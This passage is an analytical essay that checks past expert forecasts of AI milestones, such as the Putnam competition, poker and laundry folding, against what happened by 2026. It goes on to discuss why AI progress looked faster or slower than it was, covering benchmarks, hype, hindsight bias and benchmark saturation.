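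In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander graded the AI researchers' forecasts with the help of judges. He compared the year each task became possible with the year by which the median respondent had given it a 50% chance. Six milestones came sooner than forecast and six later, and he found no consistent bias. In his judgement, the forecasts for poker (2019) and high-school history essays (2023) were exactly right. Only one milestone fell outside the respondents' 90% range: AI had not yet beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure it would do by then.

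Alexander's balance of six against six depends on which forecasts he used. AI Impacts had worded each question in two ways, and he used only the answers to the wording that tends to produce earlier dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* averaged the two. Compared with those averaged dates, all 11 milestones he counted as reached came early or around the forecast year, and only four others were overdue. So even as of 2023, the 2016 respondents may have been somewhat too cautious.

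Some of the verdicts are also questionable. Alexander counted Atari games as unmet because AI had not beaten "the best human Atari players", but the survey only required AI to outperform professional game testers on every game, which DeepMind's programs did in 2020. Conversely, he counted speech transcription as achieved in 2022, but the survey specified a variety of accents and a noisy room, and recognisers still had a lot of trouble with both years later.

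### The same milestones in 2026

Alexander's even score no longer holds, mostly because of mathematics. The table gives both versions of the 2016 forecast for ten of the milestones.

| Area | Milestone | Forecast Alexander used | Averaged forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2050 | 2025 |
| Mathematics | Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | 2059 | 2026 |
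| Programming | Write code for a simple algorithm | 2026 | 2024 | 2021 |
| Language | Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Language | Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Games | Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Games | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2025 | 2020 |
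| Games | Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2020 | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| Games | Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2019 | Not by 2023 |
| Handling objects | Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021 | 2022 | Not by 2023 |

The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American university students, so hard that the typical score is close to zero. In November 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the comparison is not quite equal, but the margin is large. AI reached this milestone about 25 years ahead of the forecast.

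AI was even further ahead of the survey's forecast on new theorems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The survey's wording also required AI to choose which theorems to prove, which solving well-known problems doesn't demonstrate, but the proofs go well beyond what the milestone required.

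Grace and colleagues reported that in the autumn of 2023, even after ChatGPT's release, researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove publishable theorems and 27 years to solve a problem like Navier–Stokes. AI did both in about three years.

Researchers made the opposite mistake about folding laundry, which they thought in 2016 was five or six years away. They thought winning the Putnam was more than 30 years away. Several companies have shown robots folding clothes since 2024, but the milestone requires a robot to work as fast as an average clothes shop employee. In January 2026 Brooks described the grasping in humanoid robot companies' own videos as "painfully slow", with most robots just pinching objects between two fingers.

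Angry Birds is a weaker example of overestimation. Respondents were told to ignore whether anyone would choose to do a task, and the best-funded laboratories had little reason to spend money on an old phone game. The task may have been feasible for years without anyone making the effort.

### How the 2022 respondents did on the same list

When AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, the forecasts were much less accurate. By the time Alexander graded them in 2023, nine milestones had come earlier than forecast and none had come on time or late. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range.

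AI had already done some of the tasks. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. People may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already achieved, and so read the question as harder than it was. Alexander tested that explanation with five milestones that AI had not yet met when people answered, but that ChatGPT met about three months later. Respondents had put them between four and ten years away. The order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks also barely correlated with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

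His explanation is that many people name an interval that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. They always say that a task that seems hard but not impossible is "about five years away". The median forecast moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, which is halfway between the six years expected if respondents had only named intervals and the zero expected if they had kept their original dates.

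In 2016, 15 of the 32 dates that Alexander used were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away. People who had considered each task separately would have been unlikely to agree on round numbers so often. The 2016 forecasts were therefore accurate partly by luck, because many moderately hard tasks happened to take five to ten years.

The 2022 respondents did better on mathematics, though Alexander could not have known this in 2023. They moved the Putnam forecast from 2051 to 2027, which was two years after the actual result came, and the forecast for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. Both revisions, the two largest on the list, were in the right direction.

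Survey respondents were slow to revise most of their other forecasts. In the 2023 survey, which followed ChatGPT's release, forecasts for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and those for 11 moved later. The average change was just one year.

### Two forecasters who scored themselves

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of predictions, with dates, about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He had worked on robots for four decades and had co-founded a company that makes robot vacuum cleaners. In the version that CSA Speakers reposted as *Roboticist Rodney Brooks gives his predictions up to 2050* (2018), his main concern was that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works.

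Brooks mostly predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. The table shows some of these predictions from his July 2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Brooks's date | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service looked like this by the start of 2025 |
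| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | 15 cities in November |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2026 | No demonstration by July |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind by July |
| A new "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts the large language models of 2023 |

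Brooks thinks his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. That is broadly right for robots, which are taking longer than even he expected, though many readers thought him a pessimist in 2018.

However, he scores himself generously in two places. Waymo's service reached San Francisco about eight years before his date, but he discounts it because staff can send the cars instructions and the cars don't always stop exactly where he wants. Remote help affects the cost, but a passenger can now cross the city in a car with nobody at the wheel, and most people in 2018 would have called that driverless. He also counts large language models as the successor to deep learning that he predicted, although they are a form of deep learning.

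The form of the predictions also helped him. "No earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the technology arrives before then, so it would still be correct if the technology took until 2060. His record is good evidence that robots did not arrive early, but little evidence of whether he could predict when they would arrive.

Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, used a method that penalises mistakes in both directions. Miles Brundage, the policy researcher who had analysed AlphaGo, attached a probability to each prediction for 2017 and calculated a Brier score,

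average of (probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast that comes true adds 0.09 and one that fails adds 0.49. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Brundage scored 0.22, which he called slightly better than chance.

Seven of the 11 forecasts he scored came true, and all four misses were advances that he expected and that did not come within the year:

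- superhuman play at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge (70%)
- impressive transfer of skills between tasks (70%)
- speech recognition "essentially solved" (60%)
- a high-placed deep-learning program in the annual StarCraft tournament (60%)

His forecasts were most accurate when he could extend a line on a graph, as with average Atari scores. But the system that reached his predicted range used far more computing power than earlier ones, and systems with about as much computing power as those earlier ones fell short. He did worst when he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a sense that a topic was fashionable, which suggests that excitement within the field made some near-term advances look closer than they were.

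### Why working technology spreads slowly

The surveys asked about feasibility, which Grace and colleagues define as whether one of the best-resourced laboratories could do a task within a year if it chose to. Carmakers and Hinton were predicting what companies and hospitals would actually do. Researchers in 2016 were more cautious than the carmakers even about feasibility. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027.

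Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people predict badly because they confuse the speed of research with that of hype, deployment or economic change. In his account, software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and reshaping an economy takes more than 50 years. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and in 2012 he rode in a Google prototype on a Californian highway. Paid rides in self-driving cars did not reach half a million a week until 14 years later.

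Regulation is one reason. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after three of its cars entered a construction zone and another tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, as Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* reported. The cars still can't pick up passengers at Los Angeles International Airport, and some officials in San Diego want more power over where the cars go.

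Responsibility for accidents has also been an obstacle. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and the company was not open about what had happened. Its owner, General Motors, suspended the service and closed it down the following year. Hospitals face the same problem when they use AI to read scans, because someone has to be responsible for a missed tumour.

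Removing the driver should make a taxi much cheaper, but Waymo still pays remote staff to advise its cars, other staff to answer passengers, and gig workers to do jobs such as shutting doors left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that the staff fell behind and the cars blocked junctions. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, according to Hubbard.

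Brooks's time scales fit cars better than they fit language models. A robotaxi company has to buy vehicles and get permission in each city, while a chatbot runs on computers and phones that people already own. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that people in every boom believe their own time is different. Yet he had written in January that coding assistants had evolved rapidly over about a year and that the progress was real.

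Slow adoption is poor evidence that people overrated the research. Someone who predicted in 2016 that a car would be able to drive itself around a large city within ten years was right, even though few people have ridden in a self-driving car.

### Which fields did people overestimate?

The clearest overestimates were about machines working in the physical world. Carmakers expected self-driving cars years too early and in far too large numbers, and researchers expected robots to handle clothes sooner than they did. People also overestimated how soon success on one task would let machines replace a whole occupation. In these cases, progress did look faster than it was, because good scores on images and games were further from practical ability than they seemed.

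AI progress in mathematics came decades earlier than researchers had predicted, and progress in programming and question answering came several years earlier. A likely reason is that text, code and checkable problems were plentiful, while there was far less material for training robots. In 2016, few people had reason to think that the supply of training material would matter more than how difficult a task seems to a person.

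Most of the decade's famous predictions are famous because they failed, so they give a misleading picture of it. Newspapers still repeat Hinton's advice about radiologists and Musk's million robotaxis, but hardly anyone quotes the researchers who correctly predicted when AI would write a history essay. Being too cautious is also less embarrassing than being too confident, so the forecast of 2051 for the Putnam was never widely mocked.

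The 32 milestones are a fairer sample, since AI Impacts fixed the list before anyone knew the results. But the 2016 list could include only tasks that people thought of at the time, so it probably understates how much researchers failed to foresee. Its hardest programming task was to write a simple sorting algorithm, and none of its tasks involved making a picture from a description.

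## Why did progress look faster at the time?

Progress in the 2010s looked fast mainly because it was fast on the tasks that researchers measured. It looked even faster because one method spread to many fields within a few years, and because some people saw success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. New benchmarks, short careers and commercial incentives contributed less to the impression. Hindsight and the pace of the 2020s have made the same advances look smaller.

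### New benchmarks and a new method

The first scores on a new benchmark are often poor, because nobody has yet adapted a method to it, so the next few papers can report large gains. If that explained the sense of speed, most records should have risen steeply and then levelled off. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results from 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. They then used a clustering program to sort 1,079 series of record scores by shape:

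| Shape of the record | Series | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Large early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

Large early gains were common but not typical. The true share of benchmarks with such gains may be higher, because the researchers left out series with fewer than five entries, which excluded any benchmark that one or two papers had solved. New benchmarks explain the timing of the gains less well. New language benchmarks appeared much faster from 2015, but gains on them stayed modest until BERT and GPT-2 came out in 2018 and 2019. The benchmarks gave those models room to improve, but they can't explain why the models improved.

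The spread of a single method fits the timing better. Suppose a new method cuts errors by a third when first applied to a field, and reaches one more field every year for six years. Observers would see a breakthrough every year from only one invention, and might well expect another in the seventh year. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on interviews and publication counts, found that the number of papers on deep learning began to rise sharply in 2013 while work on other methods stayed flat. Ott and colleagues date intensive work on image classification to 2013, and notable advances in 3D vision to 2016 onwards and in image generation to 2017 onwards.

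Counting each of these successes separately exaggerates how often researchers had fundamental new ideas, but not the gains, which were just as useful in each field. One method that works in ten fields is also better evidence of generality than a separate method for each.

Most researchers also had no slower period to compare with. The median respondent in 2016 had worked in their area for six years. Attendance at AI conferences had peaked in 1986, fallen to a low around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM. In a field that doubles in size every six years and that few people leave, half the researchers will always have joined within the past six years. But short careers can't explain why more researchers reported acceleration in 2016 than in 2022.

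### Why researchers published records

Benchmarks became central to AI because funders had stopped trusting researchers' promises. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline", and the field lost most of its funding. Koch and Peterson describe how DARPA, the US military's research agency, resumed funding in the 1980s by holding contests. Teams ran their programs on recordings they had not seen, and the most accurate won the grant. In the first contest, in 1987, a hidden Markov model narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules. It won decisively a year later, when five more teams competed.

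Researchers disliked their funders' tests at first, and one complained that it was like being back in first grade. Campolo (2025) recounts in *State-of-the-Art* that those who had objected were soon testing themselves as often as they could. Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, later called the cycle of training and testing addictive.

Over time, the main machine-learning conferences came to require a record score for publication, though a record alone was not enough. Early papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see how much data each gain had required. Koch and Peterson found that tables of scores, with the best in bold, largely replaced these plots. Readers could then follow the records without noticing how much more data and computing power they required.

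Many small published gains disappeared in fair comparisons, and the growth in computing power surprised people, which is what we would expect if this culture made progress look faster than it was. But the pressure to publish can't produce a ten-point lead on a test with hidden answers, so it doesn't explain the largest advances.

The constant reuse of public test sets also did less harm than statisticians had feared. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the deep-learning revolution a triumph for benchmarking. The retest of ImageNet supports that view, since networks ranked in almost the same order on new pictures.

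Some researchers objected at the time that the scores were too narrow. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in an award speech at NeurIPS, because so little theory explained its results. Yann LeCun replied angrily that rejecting methods that work just because nobody understands them yet was like looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

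Koch and Peterson blame benchmarking for a "monoculture" in which researchers neglected alternatives to ever-larger networks. That is plausible, but the publication counts fit equally well with the simpler explanation that researchers chose deep learning because it worked better.

### Narrow tasks and general intelligence

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies that lead people to expect too much of AI. The most relevant is the belief that any success on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

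Mitchell also thought that names mislead people. A program that scores well on a "reading comprehension dataset", for example, sounds as if it can read. Another mistake is assuming that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. DeepMind called Go one of the most challenging domains, but Gary Marcus pointed out that charades, which children play, would be much harder for a machine. The last fallacy Mitchell described is that intelligence can be separated from the body.

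Mitchell's point about difficulty has held up best. She wrote in 2021 that difficult mathematics had turned out to be easier for machines than walking down a crowded pavement. AI has since succeeded at mathematics decades earlier than expected, while robots still struggle with laundry. Her argument that intelligence depends on the body looks weaker, given how much language models can do without one.

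The first-step fallacy explains some people's expectations much better than others'. It fits the hope that richer games would lead to general intelligence, and Geoffrey Hinton's inference that systems able to read scans would replace radiologists. It doesn't fit researchers as a group, whose forecast dates for human-level AI did not get earlier after AlexNet and AlphaGo. It is also a fallacy only when the first step doesn't lead to further progress, and next-word prediction, a narrow task in 2018, turned out to be a very good first step.

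### Projecting the steepest part of a trend

People may also have assumed that progress would continue at its fastest recent pace. Campolo suggests that benchmarks encourage this assumption, because a regular series of records leads researchers to expect more records. He offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't measure the effect.

Suppose a score follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 and rises fastest, by ten points a year, as it passes 50. Someone who extends that slope in a straight line will predict a score of 100 five years later, but the actual score will be 88. Earlier on the curve, the same method predicts too low a score. Five years before the midpoint, the score is 12 and rising by about four points a year, so a straight line predicts 33 at the midpoint instead of 50.

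OpenAI's 2018 estimate of the growth in training compute is the decade's clearest example, because the trend soon stopped. Forecasts of general AI fit this explanation less well, because most researchers in 2016 thought progress was speeding up but still expected general AI to be decades away.

### Who gained from high expectations?

Sociologists have studied how promises about new technologies attract money and staff. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, interviewed people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans. In the early 1990s such transplants had seemed close, and one British company expected clinical trials in 1996. A decade later the interviewees described that optimism as naive. One biotechnology researcher said that people were looking for money and that "the pressure is to hype".

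Brown and Michael draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the "certainty trough". People who produce the knowledge see its problems firsthand and are cautious. Outsiders and competitors are doubtful for other reasons. The people in between are the most confident. They use or invest in the results without seeing how researchers obtained them. Scientists can move into this group when they start raising money.

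In the 2010s, outsiders tended to expect faster progress than people working in the field did. Carmakers were more optimistic about driverless vehicles than researchers were, and some researchers complained that the public expected general intelligence too soon. Few people knew neural networks better than Hinton, but his overly optimistic prediction was about radiology, where he was an outsider judging by test scores.

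Incentives help explain who exaggerated, but they are less useful for judging whether progress was real. In *Hope Against Hype*, Brown (2003) concluded that early hopes are rarely in proportion to later results, but he was writing mainly about biotechnology. In AI, the money that followed the hype also paid for the computing power that produced the next advances, so some promises came true partly because they had attracted funding.

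### How hindsight changes the picture

In the standard experiment on hindsight, from a 1975 paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), students read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Only some were told how the war had supposedly ended. All of them then estimated, from the account alone, how likely each of four outcomes had been.

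| What the students learned | British victory | Gurkha victory |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome | 33.8% | 21.3% |
| The British won | 57.2% | 14.3% |
| The Gurkhas won | 30.3% | 38.4% |

Each group had only 20 students, but Fischhoff repeated the test with accounts of a near-riot and two therapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people who had learned of an outcome thought it had been more likely than people who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In another experiment, people who knew the outcome tried to answer as if they did not, but still overestimated what they would have known.

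Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication atlas, lists one success, with 890 people, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the effect even when the same people judged the same event more than once. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations shifted towards what had happened, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. Knowing the outcome may therefore distort people's memories of what they expected without making every success look obvious.

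In AI, this matters most when people judge advances that later succeeded. Before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, even Fei-Fei Li had begun to wonder whether the dataset was too hard. AlexNet can look like a small step now that its reliance on older designs is well known.

Memories of past hopes are just as unreliable. Ten years after much of the organ-transplant field had been optimistic, one researcher told Brown and Michael, "I've never really quite understood why people were so optimistic." AI researchers' memories of what they expected in the 2010s deserve similar caution.

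Progress in the 2010s can also look slow to people who remember it accurately, because progress in the 2020s was faster. If that comparison is the main reason, people who looked back before ChatGPT should have been more impressed than people looking back now. Jeff Dean was, but he is only one example.

### Were earlier booms similar?

In a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that was considering work on AI risk, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of many early AI forecasts. He found two earlier periods of hype, which differed more than the usual story of "springs" and "winters" suggests.

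| Boom | What impressed people | Expectations of general AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 to about 1973 | Early programs for games and reasoning | In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected it within 20 years and 42% in more than 50 | Funding cuts |
| Early 1980s | Expert systems, which applied hand-written rules | Few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect | Falling investment and conference attendance |
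| 2010s | Deep learning | Even odds by 2061, according to the 2016 survey | More investment and faster progress |

People became too optimistic during the first AI boom even without benchmarks. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a veteran language researcher recalled the early measure of success as "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before." The first-step fallacy fits this period best, because some founders of the field believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence.

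Later writers exaggerated early AI researchers' optimism. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Muehlhauser points out that, in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their advantage in jobs that needed flexibility or personal contact. A magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as promising human-level intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

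The expert systems of the 1980s fit the incentives explanation better. By 1986, one of them was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year, so companies had good reason to invest. But the systems often failed in situations their rules did not cover.

Mitchell expected AI's cycle of booms and winters to continue after 2021, but so far it hasn't. Three booms are too few to establish a rule, and anyone who had expected the third to end like the first two would have been wrong.

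### The swing of 2025

Expectations moved in both directions within a year after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. In the podcast *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recorded in January, Wiblin (2026) tracked the change using the forecasting site Metaculus. At the start of 2025, its users expected general AI in July 2031, about six and a half years away. A year later they expected it in November 2033, nearly eight years away.

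Wiblin traced the early excitement to a hope that models trained on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, would also improve at messier work, but they mostly didn't. He reported that more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from giving them longer to think. Companies could afford to increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but not from one minute to a hundred, so analysts expected slower progress in 2026. He was not confident in this reasoning, because companies had always found something else to scale up when one approach reached its limits.

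Contrary to the expected slowdown, Epoch AI's index kept rising quickly in 2026, and AI solved a series of famous mathematical problems. The point about messy work has held up better, since METR found in November that models still did worse on tasks that required judgement. People who moved their predicted dates back in late 2025 were right about a weakness of the models but overestimated how much it would slow progress.

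The swing fits much better with people projecting the latest trend, which was rapid progress at the start of the year and disappointing progress at the end. Commercial incentives can't explain it by themselves, because companies had as much reason to promote their models in late 2025 as in January.

### Causes that can also hide progress

Old benchmarks can hide progress as easily as new ones can exaggerate it. Once the best systems are close to the maximum score, a much better model gains almost nothing. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks and judged nearly half of them saturated, meaning that scores could no longer reliably separate the top models. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and keeping the test answers private made little difference. Their index is

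S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the margin of error on that gap. An index near 1 means that the top models are almost indistinguishable.

The result depends heavily on how the study calculated the margin of error. To stop large tests from dominating, it counted a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100. If the best score on such a test is 95% and the fifth-best is 94%, the saturation index is 0.91, which the study classes as very high. If all 10,000 questions are counted, the index is close to zero. Varying this setting hardly changed the ranking of benchmarks, so the link with age is more secure than the figure of nearly half.

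Researchers who value only record scores can also underrate an idea whose benefits appear later, such as the Transformer, whose advantage grew with scale. Critics who had learned to distrust early progress had a similar reason to dismiss GPT-2, which summarized and translated poorly.

When one method spreads across many fields, progress seems to slow once the spread ends, even if the method keeps improving. This is because each field can have only one first success with the method. The diminishing returns that François Chollet saw in 2017 were in fields that had already adopted it.
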